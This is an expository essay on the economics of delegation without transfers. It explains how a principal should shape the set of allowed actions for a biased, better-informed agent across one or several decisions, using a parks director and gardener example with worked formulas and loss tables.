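# Delegating several decisions at once: what shape should the set of allowed actions take?

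## Delegation without payment and the limit on a single decision

The theory of delegation, a branch of economics, studies how much freedom to give someone who knows more about a decision than the person in charge but wants something a little different. Take a city parks director who approves a season's plan for a large public garden. The head gardener carries out the plan and may adjust the water, fertiliser, hours of seasonal labour, and number of new plants. He sees the soil and the weather every day and she doesn't, so she has good reason to let him adjust them. But he gets the compliments when the garden looks lush and never sees the bill, so he tends to want more of all four than she would choose if she knew what he knows. Municipal pay scales fix his salary, so she can't offer him a bonus for restraint. She can only announce in advance which combinations of the four he may choose.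 She could set a separate limit on each, or she could set a joint rule under which the more water he uses, the less fertiliser he is allowed, and then she would have to decide what shape that rule should have.

Economists call the director the principal and the gardener the agent. The state is the set of hidden facts that the agent observes and the principal does not. With several decisions, it may be a single number (a dry spell that affects every decision) or one number per decision. A party's ideal action is the one it would choose in a given state if unrestricted. The bias is the agent's ideal action minus the principal's, and with several decisions it becomes a bias vector, with one such gap per decision. Most of the theory measures harm by quadratic loss, which is the squared distance between the action taken and a party's ideal, added over decisions. A miss of 0.2 therefore does four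 times as much harm as a miss of 0.1, so both parties prefer two misses of 0.1 to one of 0.2.

Koessler and Martimort (2008), in *Multidimensional Communication Mechanisms*, give several reasons for assuming that payments are unavailable: the law may forbid a regulator to pay the firms it oversees, bureaucrats may respond only weakly to money, and a principal may be unable to commit to paying. Without payments, the principal must choose between rigid rules, which ignore what the agent knows, and discretion, which the agent will use partly for his own ends.

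### Why a menu is enough

The delegation set is the set of actions, or combinations of actions, from which the agent may choose. A principal who only specifies such a set may seem to be giving something up, because she could instead ask the agent to report what he sees and commit to a formula that turns each report into an action.

If the formula involves no chance, she gains nothing by using it instead of a menu. Suppose the formula sets water at 0.3 after the report "wet", 0.5 after "normal" and 0.7 after "dry". The gardener knows the formula, so he will send whichever report produces the amount he likes best. Letting him choose directly from a menu of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 leads to the same choice in every state. Conversely, any menu defines a formula that gives the agent whatever he would have picked from the menu in the state he reports, so he has no reason to lie. Economists call this equivalence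 the taxation principle. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, use it to reduce the contracting problem to the choice of a set, and Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, uses it with any number of decisions.

The equivalence does not cover lotteries, which are rules that answer the agent's report with a random action whose odds the principal has fixed in advance. Under quadratic loss, randomness hurts both parties, so the principal can discourage a tempting report by attaching risk to it. The risk works rather like a fine whose proceeds go to no one. Whether it is worth the loss to her own payoff depends on the problem, and in the basic single-decision case it isn't.

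When there is only one decision, the principal can only flatten the agent's response at the ends of the menu or remove actions from the middle. If the action rose smoothly with the agent's report while staying below his ideal, he would exaggerate slightly to get a higher action. So between jumps, the action must either equal the agent's ideal or stay constant. Economists call it pooling when different states lead to the same action because a limit binds. The action can also jump at a state where the agent is indifferent between the lower action and the higher one. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) compares the resulting pattern to escalators and stairs, and credits the underlying result to *Communication in Settings with No. Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991).

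### The best cap on one decision

The state s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent's ideal action is s, and the principal's is s − b, where b is a positive constant. Two extreme policies serve as benchmarks for the principal.

Under full discretion, the agent faces no restrictions and always takes s, which is b above the principal's ideal, so the principal's loss is b² in every state. Under no discretion, the principal fixes the action at the average of her ideals, 1/2 − b. Her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.0833, regardless of the bias.

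Now let her set a cap c and leave the agent free below it. In states below c he takes his ideal and she loses b². In states above c he takes c, and she loses (c − s + b)². Her expected loss is

L(c) = c·b² + ∫ (c − s + b)² ds, with the integral running from s = c to s = 1.

Differentiating with respect to c gives

L′(c) = (1 − c)·(2b − (1 − c)).

When b is below 1/2, this is negative for c below 1 − 2b and positive for c between 1 − 2b and 1, so the best cap is 1 − 2b.

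The cap c can also be derived more quickly. Moving it changes the agent's action only in the states above it, so it should equal the principal's average ideal action across those states. The average of those states is (1 + c)/2, so her average ideal action is (1 + c)/2 − b. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − 2b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states the same condition for distributions other than the uniform.

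When c = 1 − 2b, the states below the cap contribute (1 − 2b)·b² to the loss and the states above it contribute (2/3)·b³, for a total of b² − (4/3)·b³. The cap therefore reduces the principal's loss by (4/3)·b³ relative to full discretion. Koessler and Martimort analyze the opposite case, in which the agent wants less than the principal. The best rule is then a floor at twice the bias, which reduces the loss by the same amount.

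| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, the cap hardly matters because the agent can be trusted in nearly every state. At b = 1/4, the cap removes a third of the loss from full discretion. At b = 0.4, using the cap is only a little better than deciding without the agent. At b = 1/2, the cap reaches 0 and binds in every state, so the agent has no discretion left. For any larger bias, the principal picks the action herself.

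### When a single interval is the best menu

The discussion so far assumed that the principal would use a cap. She could also ban a middle range of actions while allowing those on either side.

In the uniform case, a hole in the set of allowed actions below the cap only hurts the principal. If the hole has width g, agents whose ideal action lies in its lower half move down to its bottom edge, and those in the upper half move up to its top edge. The average action stays the same, so the hole does not reduce the bias, but actions follow the state less closely, which lowers the principal's expected payoff by g³/12.

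A narrow hole can benefit the principal if low states are much more common than high ones, since more agents then move down than up. With constant bias, this happens where the density of states falls, in proportional terms, faster than 1/b. Ball and Gao set this rate as their limit on the density. The limit is loose when the bias is small. At b = 1/4, for example, the density would have to fall at a proportional rate of more than 4 per unit of the state.

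Economists have extended the case for a single interval well beyond the uniform example. According to *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013), Bengt Holmström, who first posed the delegation problem in 1977, mostly assumed an interval and looked for the best one, though he also proved for one quadratic example that no other set does better. Melumad and Shibano let the bias vary linearly with the state and found that an interval remains optimal unless the bias is very sensitive to the state. Alonso and Matouschek kept quadratic loss but allowed any pattern of bias. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be optimal, which they showed holds when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

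Amador and Bagwell then dropped the assumption of quadratic loss. One of their results covers an agent who always wants more than the principal, where the difference between their payoffs depends on the action but not on the state. A cap is then the best rule if an interior cap satisfies the averaging condition, the density of states never falls, and the agent's payoff is at most twice as sharply curved as the principal's. Kleiner adds that with quadratic loss and constant bias, an interval (possibly a single point) is the best rule, even when lotteries are allowed, whenever the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. Uniform and normal densities both qualify. A log-concave density can fall steeply, but it falls most steeply at the top, where the cap has already removed the actions.

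Caps of this kind are common in practice. Amador and Bagwell's example is the World Trade Organization, whose members negotiate maximum tariffs rather than exact ones. In their model, the agreement is in place before the importing government learns how hard its domestic industry is lobbying. The government sets its tariff at the ceiling if the pressure is heavy and below it if the pressure is light. Real governments often charge less than their ceilings allow, which fits the model, although a negotiator might favour a ceiling for many other reasons.

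Under some other assumptions, the best menu again has gaps. In Melumad and Shibano's setting, it has just two actions if the bias is sensitive enough to the state. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to work to learn the state. The principal may benefit from banning the middling action the agent would pick if he stayed uninformed, because the ban makes staying uninformed less attractive. Amador and colleagues cite hospitals that offer volunteers a few fixed shifts and charities that suggest a few donation amounts as everyday examples of menus made of separate points.

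The problem is harder when the principal has no idea how likely the various states are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known constant bias b and judges each rule by its loss in the worst state. When b is at most 1/2, no fixed menu can guarantee the principal a loss below b². Her loss under the cap at 1 − 2b never exceeds b², so a principal who doubts the uniform assumption can keep that cap without increasing her worst-case loss.

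She can do better by randomising. In an example from He and colleagues with b = 1/2, she fixes the action with probability 1/3 and otherwise offers a range, which lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best random rule always allows one default action, always bans the actions just above it, and sometimes also allows a higher interval with random ends. At b = 1/4, though, that rule's worst-case loss is 0.0594 by their formula, compared with 0.0625 for the plain cap, which is a small gain for having to set someone's instructions at random.

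### Two caps side by side

Suppose the agent makes two decisions. Each has its own state, the two states are independent and uniform, and the bias is b on both. The obvious policy is to solve the single-decision problem twice, capping each action at 1 − 2b, so that the allowed pairs form a square. With unequal biases the square becomes a rectangle, and with more decisions it becomes a box. "Box" is also the usual name for separate limits of any kind, where the range allowed for each decision does not depend on the others. Under linked limits, what the agent may do on one decision depends on what he chooses on another.

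At b = 1/4 the box allows up to 0.5 on each decision, and the principal's expected loss is twice 0.0417, or 0.0833. Some of that loss is waste. When a state lies above 0.75, the agent wants more than 0.75 and the principal wants more than 0.5, so both would like to exceed the cap. With two decisions, this happens on at least one of them 44% of the time. Kleiner uses the same observation to motivate linking decisions. With a single decision the principal can't fix this, because if she raised the cap, the agent would also use the extra room in intermediate states, where she doesn't want him to.

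With two decisions, the principal can trade one against the other. Suppose the state is 1 for the first decision and 0.5 for the second. The agent would like the pair (1, 0.5), and the principal would like (0.75, 0.25). Inside the box he picks (0.5, 0.5), which gives her a loss of 0.125 and him a loss of 0.25. If she could impose her preferred pair, her loss would be zero and his would be 0.125, half his loss under the box. Both would gladly accept more of the first in exchange for less of the second, but the box doesn't allow that trade.

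Some exchanges leave the principal worse off. If she keeps the box and adds the pair (0.75, 0.25) to the menu, the agent will choose it in the state just described, but also when the states are 0.7 and 0.3, where the box would have held him to (0.5, 0.3). Switching gives him 0.25 more on the first decision and only 0.05 less on the second, and it doubles the principal's loss from 0.065 to 0.13. Averaged over all states, the extra pair raises her expected loss from 0.0833 to about 0.0888. She has to set the terms of the exchange so that the agent gives up enough on one decision for what he gains on the other.

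The high states also account for little of the principal's loss. At b = 1/4 she loses 0.0417 on each decision, and only an eighth of that arises in states where both parties want to exceed the cap. Three quarters arises in lower states, where the cap does not bind and the agent overshoots by the full bias. A joint rule that saves her a lot must therefore restrain him in those states too, by ensuring that a high choice on one decision leaves him worse off on the other.

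For a bias of 1/2 or more, the box shrinks to a single point and the agent's knowledge goes entirely unused.

Economists disagree about what, if anything, should replace the box. Alex Frankel showed in 2016 that for independent, normally distributed states the best rule is a cap on a weighted sum of the actions. Koessler and Martimort study an agent who knows one hidden fact that bears on two decisions. Their rule links the decisions along a curve and lets him pick any point on it. In Kleiner's model each decision has its own hidden fact, and he works out the exact best set, which can be nonconvex, meaning that it may contain two combinations without containing all the mixtures between them. Alonso, Gan and Hu argued in 2026 for a convex set, which does contain all such mixtures, when the principal does not know how the agent weighs one decision against another. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026),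 in *Prior-Free Delegation*, defend separate rules for a principal who does not know how the states are distributed or how they move together.

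## One limit on a weighted total of the decisions

An agent who makes one decision can always claim that it calls for more, but an agent who makes twenty can't claim this every time if the principal knows roughly how often it is true. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this observation into a general theorem about group decisions that doesn't require payments.

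In the first example, two voters choose between options a and b. Each voter's preference for b over a has strength −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability and independently of the other's. They would like to pick the option with the higher total, so if one mildly prefers a and the other strongly prefers b, b should win. But they can't find out who feels strongly from a single ballot, because both would claim to. The best they can do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

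Now suppose they face two such votes, and each may mark only one as the vote he feels strongly about. If he marks falsely, he uses his only mark on the issue he cares about less and can't mark the other.

With K votes, each voter must report each of the four strengths on exactly a quarter of them, and the rule then treats the reports as true. To report a 1 as a 2, a voter must report a real 2 as a 1, and he would rather win the vote where his preference really is a 2. So he lies only when his true preferences don't split evenly into quarters and the quota forces him to. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as K grows, each person's payoff per vote in every equilibrium approaches what the target rule would give. The target can be any rule that is efficient in advance, meaning no other rule would raise one person's expected payoff without lowering someone else's.

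The share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. In the voting example, it is about 7% with 100 votes and 0.7% with 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the 2007 paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, and the theorem still holds with a looser bound.

Delegation doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that each person's payoff depends only on the outcome and his own information, whereas the principal's payoff depends on facts that only the agent sees. The idea still applies, though. Suppose the parks director gives the gardener a list of ten quantities of water and asks him to assign one to each of ten flower beds. He wants more water on every bed than she does, but the list fixes the total. Under quadratic loss and a constant bias, he does best by giving the largest quantity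 to the driest bed, the next largest to the next driest, and so on, which is what she would do herself.

### Fixing the total

A list is stricter than it needs to be. If the gardener's only fault is that he wants too much everywhere, the director can fix the total and let him choose the individual quantities.

Take N decisions with the same bias b on each, and suppose the principal requires the actions to add up to T. Write s̄ for the average of the N states. Left alone, the agent would choose the states themselves, for an average action of s̄, but the rule requires an average of T/N. Quadratic loss makes several small misses cheaper than one large one, so he spreads the adjustment evenly:

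aᵢ = sᵢ − (s̄ − T/N).

The principal's ideal action on decision i is sᵢ − b. Subtracting it from the agent's choice gives

aᵢ − (sᵢ − b) = T/N − (s̄ − b).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so every action differs from the principal's ideal by the same amount, which is the difference between the average she required and the average of her ideal actions. If she guessed the average of her ideal actions correctly, she would get her ideal action on every decision.

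For example, suppose the bias is 0.2 and the states are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so her ideal actions are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. She doesn't know the states, but if they are uniformly distributed she expects an ideal of 0.3 on each decision, so she fixes the total at 0.9. The agent wants a total of 1.8, so he cuts 0.3 from each action and chooses 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each action is 0.1 below her ideal, so the differences between them are exactly the ones she would have chosen.

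The best total is N times her expected ideal action. Her expected loss per decision is then the variance of the average of her ideal actions. If the states are independent and each has variance σ², that is

loss per decision = σ²/N.

The bias does not appear in the formula, so a badly biased agent does no more harm than a slightly biased one, as long as the principal knows the bias and sets the total accordingly. Her loss summed over all N decisions is σ², which is what she would lose by making a single decision without the agent. For uniform states, this is 1/12 however many decisions she delegates.

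Separate caps, by contrast, have a loss per decision of b² − (4/3)·b³ however many decisions there are. At b = 1/4, this equals the fixed total's loss when there are two decisions and exceeds it when there are three or more. At b = 0.1, the loss per decision from separate caps is already low, at 0.0087, and the fixed total does better only when there are at least ten decisions. With a hundred decisions, the fixed total's loss per decision is 0.0008.

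The fixed total also beats the list of prescribed actions, because it leaves the agent free to choose how far apart the actions are. For N uniform decisions, the best list has a total loss of N/(6(N + 1)). This is 1/9 for two decisions and approaches 1/6, twice the loss of the fixed total, as N grows.

The list, however, works against more kinds of bias than a limit on the total does. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) gives the example of a teacher who may award any grades so long as the class average is 3.0. If she is generous or harsh by a constant amount, she and the school disagree only about the average, and fixing it removes the disagreement. But a teacher who would rather give everyone a B can do so under this rule, and the school then learns nothing about her students.

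### What the principal has to know

The formula σ²/N applies when the principal sets the total correctly on average. If she overestimates her expected ideal action by δ, every action is too high by δ on average, and her loss per decision becomes σ²/N + δ². The second term doesn't shrink as she adds decisions. With a hundred uniform decisions, a δ of only 0.03 would add slightly more to her loss than the randomness in the states does.

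The states also need to be independent so that they average out. A drought that makes every flower bed drier shifts the average nearly as much as it shifts a single bed, however many beds the total includes.

Lawyers have run into similar problems with regulatory budgets, which limit a regulator's total activity instead of requiring a review of each regulation. Listokin (2014) argues against such a budget for the US Environmental Protection Agency because it is difficult to quantify what the budget would limit and to know the parameters of the distribution from which the cases come. The second difficulty is the δ² problem. A hospital that treats thousands of similar patients a year might know its average well, but a regulator facing a new industry probably wouldn't.

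### Choosing the weights

If the biases differ across decisions, a plain total is the wrong thing to fix. The right one comes from comparing the two parties' payoffs. Let bᵢ be the bias on decision i. Expanding the squares gives

agent's payoff = principal's payoff + 2·Σ bᵢaᵢ + terms that depend only on the states.

The agent can't change the states, so he ranks actions differently from the principal only because of the sum Σ bᵢaᵢ. If that sum is fixed, they rank all the remaining combinations identically. The weights in the total should therefore be proportional to the bias vector.

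Suppose the gardener's bias is 0.3 on water and 0.1 on fertiliser. The director should limit three times the water plus the fertiliser, so that he must give up 0.3 of fertiliser for an extra 0.1 of water. If the states are 0.8 and 0.6, he wants (0.8, 0.6) and she wants (0.5, 0.5). His weighted total is 3.0 and hers is 2.0. If she has set the limit at 2.0, he cuts water by 0.3 and fertiliser by 0.1, in proportion to the weights, and arrives at her ideal.

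With equal weights and a limit of 1.0 on the plain sum, he would take 0.2 off each and choose (0.6, 0.4). The sum is the one she wants, but the plan has too much water and too little fertiliser, so she loses 0.02. This loss occurs in every state where the limit binds. When the principal uses equal weights on a fixed total, her loss per decision rises by the variance of the biases across decisions. This increase, like the loss from an error in the total, doesn't go away as the number of decisions grows.

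A decision on which the two parties agree has a bias of zero, so it gets a weight of zero and the agent can choose it freely. Decisions with opposite biases get weights with opposite signs. If the gardener wanted 0.2 more water than the director but 0.2 less seasonal labour, the director should limit water minus labour. He could then use more water only by hiring people for more hours, which he'd rather avoid.

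The calculation so far counts a miss on each decision equally. Suppose instead that a miss on water harms both parties four times as much as the same miss on fertiliser, and that the bias is 0.2 on both. Under an equally weighted limit, the gardener would cut fertiliser four times as much as water, because cutting fertiliser hurts him less. The director wants equal cuts, and she gets them by giving water four times the weight, so that each unit of water he cuts counts four times as much towards meeting the limit.

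In general, if a miss on decision i has cost weight wᵢ, its weight in the total should be wᵢbᵢ. Rescaling gives the same answer. If water is measured in units half the size, every number for water doubles and its square quadruples. Misses on the two decisions then count equally, but the bias on water is now 0.4, compared with 0.2 for fertiliser, so the weights are 2 to 1 in the new units. Converting back to the old units doubles the weight on water again, giving 4 to 1. This rule requires both parties to use the same cost weights and the principal to know them. A principal who doesn't know how the agent makes these trade-offs has a harder problem.

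### From a fixed total to a ceiling

A principal whose agent wants too much has no reason to force him up to a fixed total T. If he would choose a total below T on his own, she wants an even lower one, so requiring T moves the actions away from both parties' ideals. A ceiling of T therefore always does at least as well as a fixed total of T.

*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) makes the main case for such a ceiling. It takes the familiar advice to cap an agent against his bias and extends it to many decisions. When the biases are constant, the cap becomes a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions. If the states are also independent draws from the same normal distribution, this ceiling is exactly optimal. Under much weaker assumptions about biases and distributions, caps still bring the principal's payoff close to its ideal when there are many independent decisions.

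The payoff comparison above suggests why caps should also work when the bias isn't constant. Suppose the agent's payoff equals the principal's plus an extra benefit that depends on the actions but not on the states. A limit on the total extra benefit then plays the same role as the earlier limit on the weighted sum. If the gardener's compliments grew faster and faster with the amount of water, he would have to give up more fertiliser for each further unit of water than for the last, and the boundary of the allowed set would curve. Frankel likewise interprets the shape of the cap as a guide to the rate at which the agent should trade an increase in one action for a decrease in another.

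His applications are political delegation, capital investment, the regulation of monopoly prices and tariff policy. In the investment case, the limit works much like an ordinary budget. A division manager who wants to spend too much on every project can fund a promising one generously, but has to take the money from the others. A cap on a weighted average of tariffs would let a government protect one industry more heavily if it protects another less, which a separate ceiling on each tariff doesn't allow.

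The exact result requires much stronger assumptions than the approximate one, including a normal distribution. When two decisions have equal biases, the pair of states can be described by its sum and difference. The parties disagree about the sum of the actions but agree about their difference.

Now make the principal's problem easier by supposing that she can see the difference between the states for herself. Only the sum remains to be delegated, so she has a single decision with a constant bias. Kleiner's single-decision result applies, so with a log-concave density no rule beats a cap, even one that uses lotteries. (She could also distort the difference between the actions to discourage high claims, but that would hurt both parties equally, just as a lottery does, so it doesn't help either.)

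If the two states are independent normal variables with the same variance, their sum is independent of their difference. The principal would therefore learn nothing about the sum from seeing the difference, and she would set the same cap on the sum whatever she saw. Since she can set that cap without seeing the difference, it does as well in the real problem as the best rule does in the easier one, where she sees it, so no other rule can beat it.

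Kleiner gives conditions under which a weighted cap is optimal, and a sufficient condition follows from the argument just given. The states can be split into a part along the bias vector and a remainder. A weighted cap is optimal if the part along the bias vector has a log-concave density that is the same for every value of the remainder. The states needn't be normal or independent of each other. But if they are independent, the condition is very restrictive, because a theorem of Sergei Bernstein shows that two independent variables have an independent sum and difference only if both are normal.

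However, it is enough that the best cap doesn't depend on the difference, even if the sum does. When the bias is large, this can hold for distributions very different from the normal.

### Two uniform decisions

The earlier example has two decisions with independent uniform states and the same bias on each. Actions may be negative, so it is best to think of them as departures from some standard level.

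When the bias is 2/3 on each decision, separate limits leave the agent no discretion, so the principal fixes each action at 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 and loses 1/6 in total. If she instead fixes only the sum, at −1/3, and lets the heavily biased agent decide which action should be higher, her total loss halves to 1/12. If the states are 0.9 and 0.3, he chooses 0.13 and −0.47, while her ideals are 0.23 and −0.37.

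No rule of any shape can do better here. Given the difference between the two states, their sum is uniform around 1. A principal who knew the difference would still face a bias so large that she would fix the sum of the actions at −1/3, whatever the difference was. This holds for any bias of at least 1/2. The best ceiling on the sum then binds in every state, so it is the same rule as the fixed total.

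At a bias of 1/4, the separate caps and the best fixed total (1 − 2/4 = 0.5) both lose 1/12. The tie is a coincidence, since the caps constrain too little in low states, while the fixed total prevents the overall level from adjusting to the states.

Capping the sum of the decisions at c improves on both. Let S be the sum of the two states. The density of S rises from 0 at S = 0 to 1 at S = 1, then falls back to 0 at S = 2.

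- When S is at most c, the agent takes his ideal actions and the principal loses 2·(1/4)² = 0.125.
- When S is above c, he takes (S − c)/2 off each action, and she loses 2·(1/4 − (S − c)/2)², which simplifies to (S − c − 1/2)²/2.

The averaging condition for a single cap applies to the sum as well. The ceiling should equal the principal's average ideal sum in the states where it binds, and her ideal sum is S − 1/2. So the average of S − c, taken over the states with S above c, has to be 1/2. For c below 1, the probability that S exceeds c is 1 − c²/2, and the expected excess over all states, counting zero where there is none, is 1 − c + c³/6. The condition is therefore

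1 − c + c³/6 = (1/2)·(1 − c²/2), or 2c³ + 3c² − 12c + 6 = 0.

The root between 0 and 1 is c ≈ 0.653. The ceiling is slack in 21% of states, which contribute 0.213 × 0.125 = 0.0267 to the expected loss. Integrating the squared term over the other 79% gives 0.0376. The total expected loss is 0.0643, about 23% less than under either alternative.

The same calculation for other biases gives the following total losses.

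| Bias on each decision | Full discretion | Separate caps | Fixed total | Best ceiling on the sum | Level of that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0173 | 0.0833 | 0.0182 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0643 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.3200 | 0.1493 | 0.0833 | 0.0820 | 0.22 |
| 0.67 | 0.8889 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | −0.33 |

In the first row, separate caps do better than a ceiling on the sum. With a small bias, the principal wants to restrain the agent only when his claims are extreme. Separate caps at 0.8 do this whenever either state is very high, but a ceiling of 1.40 on the sum doesn't restrain him when the other state is low. For two uniform decisions, separate caps are better whenever the bias is below 4/27, or about 0.15. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it shows that linking the decisions with a weighted cap is not always an improvement.

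At a bias of 1/4, the gains from a ceiling on the sum over separate caps come from states in which the agent wants a moderate or lopsided combination. When the states are 0.7 and 0.3, he chooses about (0.53, 0.13) under the ceiling, close to the principal's ideal of (0.45, 0.05). Her loss is 0.012, compared with 0.065 under separate caps. When the states are 1 and 0.5, her loss is 0.060 under the ceiling and 0.125 under separate caps.

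The ceiling does badly when both states are high. If both are 1, the principal would like each decision to be 0.75. Each is 0.5 under the separate caps but only 0.33 under the ceiling, which raises her loss from 0.125 to 0.36. The agent can't benefit from lowering one decision to raise the other, since he needs both to be higher.

This also shows why the ceiling isn't quite the best rule at this bias. If the principal could see the difference between the states, she would allow a sum of up to 1 when the states were equal and lower the limit to 0.5 as they moved apart. A single ceiling of 0.65 is a compromise between these limits. She can't apply the sliding limit directly, because the agent chooses how far apart to set the actions and would adjust them to get a higher limit. A curved boundary can recover some of the sliding limit's benefit. But even a principal who could see the difference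 between the states would lose 0.0573 on average, so no rule can reduce the ceiling's loss of 0.0643 by more than about 11%.

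## Tying two decisions together when the agent knows one hidden fact

A limit on a total works well when each decision depends on its own hidden fact, because the facts average out. They can't when every decision depends on the same fact. Koessler and Martimort study this case for two decisions and find that the principal can still gain by linking them, provided the agent is more biased on one than on the other.

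Suppose the parks director also makes rules about two routine jobs, mowing and weeding. The hidden fact is how fast everything is growing this season, s, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gardener finds both jobs dull and wants to do less of each than the director would like. In suitable units, he would put s into each job, while the director wants s + d₁ of mowing and s + d₂ of weeding, where d₂ is larger than d₁. The agent's biases are therefore negative, with sizes d₁ and d₂. Let d̄ be the average of these sizes and Δ be d₂ − d₁. The same results hold for an agent who wants too much, with caps in place of floors.

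If the director treats the jobs separately and both biases are below 1/2, her best rule is to set floors of 2d₁ on mowing and 2d₂ on weeding.

### The gap between the decisions as a price

Let a₁ be the amount of mowing and a₂ the amount of weeding. Write x for their sum and g for the gap a₂ − a₁. The two quadratic losses then become

gardener's loss = (x − 2s)²/2 + g²/2

director's loss = (x − 2s − 2d̄)²/2 + (g − Δ)²/2.

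The gardener wants a low total and no gap, since in his view growth calls for equal amounts of both jobs. The director wants a higher total and a gap of Δ. If she relied on his description of the season, he would say that growth was slow so that he could do less work. She can discourage this by attaching a wide gap to low totals and a narrow gap to high ones. He can still choose a low total, but then he has to do the two jobs in proportions he dislikes.

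The gap serves the same purpose as the risk in a lottery, which McGovern and colleagues liken to burning money, but it works better because the director wants some gap anyway. A small change in either direction from her preferred gap of Δ lowers her payoff by only the square of the change, while it affects the gardener's payoff in proportion to the change.

This is enough to make some discretion worthwhile even for a badly biased agent. Suppose the biases are 0.6 and 0.8. Both are above 1/2, so under separate limits the director would fix each job at her average ideal, 1.1 of mowing and 1.3 of weeding, and her expected loss would be 0.1667. Let her instead offer two pairs:

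- 1.06 of mowing and 1.33 of weeding, a total of 2.39 with a gap of 0.27
- 1.14 of mowing and 1.27 of weeding, a total of 2.41 with a gap of 0.13

The gardener always prefers a smaller total and a smaller gap. The extra work bothers him most when growth is slow, so he takes the first pair when s is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. The total now moves in the direction the director wants, and her expected loss falls to 0.1642.

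A menu of this kind helps however large the biases are, as long as they differ. If she moves the total by a small amount, both her gain and the change in the gap needed to keep the gardener honest are proportional to that amount. Her loss from changing the gap is proportional to the square of the change, so for a small enough move the gain is larger. With equal biases, her preferred gap is zero, and a small gap barely matters to the gardener. She would need a much wider one to influence him, and when the biases are large, she would lose at least as much from it as she gained.

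Koessler and Martimort (2012), in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, state the general result that delegation is "always strictly valuable" if the biases differ. The gain always exists, but it can be tiny. In the example, two pairs save 1.5% of the loss, although a full curve of options would save more.

The claim is also broader than the one in their 2008 working paper, which assumed both biases were below 1/2 to set aside cases where a principal dealing with one decision would leave no discretion. The working paper considered only deterministic, continuous rules with at most a few kinks, while the published version says that the optimal rule is continuous and deterministic. In 2008 they wrote that "delegation sets are never optimal", meaning separate ranges for the two decisions. The optimal rule was already a menu, because the principal can draw a curve and let the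 agent pick a point on it. The 2012 paper instead says that delegation sets take more complex shapes.

### The incentive condition

Suppose the director publishes a schedule with an amount of mowing a₁(r) and an amount of weeding a₂(r) for each reported growth rate r. When the true rate is s, the gardener picks the report that minimises

(a₁(r) − s)² + (a₂(r) − s)².

He reports truthfully if r = s is the best choice. Differentiating with respect to r and then setting r = s gives

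a₁′(s)·(a₁(s) − s) + a₂′(s)·(a₂(s) − s) = 0.

In addition, the total a₁ + a₂ must never fall as s rises.

With one decision there is only one term and it must be zero, so the principal can only flatten the agent's response. With two decisions the terms only have to cancel, so both actions can differ from the gardener's ideal and still respond to the state, provided that his gain from misreporting on one job equals his loss on the other. If a different principal controlled each job, neither could arrange this exchange alone.

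The simplest schedule of this type keeps the gap constant, with mowing at s − Δ/2 and weeding at s + Δ/2. The gardener does a little less mowing than he'd like and a little more weeding, and the two temptations offset each other exactly. The director gets her preferred gap in every state, but the total is still the one the gardener would have chosen. Koessler and Martimort therefore add a floor, so that when s is below 2d̄, the gardener must take the pair assigned to 2d̄. The allowed set is a straight line with a lower end, and the floor is halfway between the two floors the director would have set separately.

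### Turning the gap into a payment

The best schedule need not be a straight line, and finding it requires a different set of variables. Take minus half the gardener's loss as his payoff and expand the squares:

payoff = s·x − t − s², where t = (x² + g²)/4.

Economists use nearly the same expression for a customer who buys x units, values each at s and pays t. The last term depends only on the state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. For a given total x, the director can raise t by widening the gap, but she can't lower it below x²/4, its value when the gap is zero.

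In an ordinary pricing problem, the seller receives what the buyer pays, so the payment enters both payoffs in a simple way. Here the director receives no payment. The gap helps her up to Δ and hurts her beyond it, which makes the problem hard.

Let v(s) be half the gardener's loss in state s when he chooses the best pair on the menu. Because he is already choosing optimally, a small change in the state affects v only directly, and not through the change in his choice. This gives

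v′(s) = 2s − x(s).

The total is therefore 2s − v′. Since v equals (x − 2s)²/4 + g²/4, the gap is √(4v − v′²). A single function v now determines both actions in every state, and the director's loss becomes

d₁² + d₂² + 2v + 2d̄·v′ − Δ·√(4v − v′²).

The first two terms are her loss under full discretion. The third is the loss they both bear when she pushes the gardener away from his ideal. The fourth is a benefit if v falls as s rises, that is, if low claims leave him worse off than high ones. The last is the benefit from the gap.

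She has to find the function v that minimises the average of this expression over s. Problems in which the unknown is a whole function belong to the calculus of variations. This one is awkward because the slope of the square root becomes infinite where the gap is zero, so Koessler and Martimort first prove that a best function exists. They then apply the Euler–Lagrange equation, the standard condition that no small change to the function improves the result. The state s does not appear in the loss except through v and v′, and this allows them to integrate the equation once. In the present notation, the result is

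g = 2Δ·v/(v + k),

where k is a positive constant. Combining it with g² = 4v − v′² gives an equation for the slope of v, so v can be traced from one end of the range to the other.

Two further conditions determine k and the values of v at s = 0 and s = 1. First, v is unconstrained at both ends, so a small change in v′ there must leave the director's loss unchanged. This means that in the lowest and highest states, the two actions exceed the gardener's ideal in the ratio d₁ to d₂. Second, k must be such that v goes from its starting value to its end value exactly as s goes from 0 to 1.

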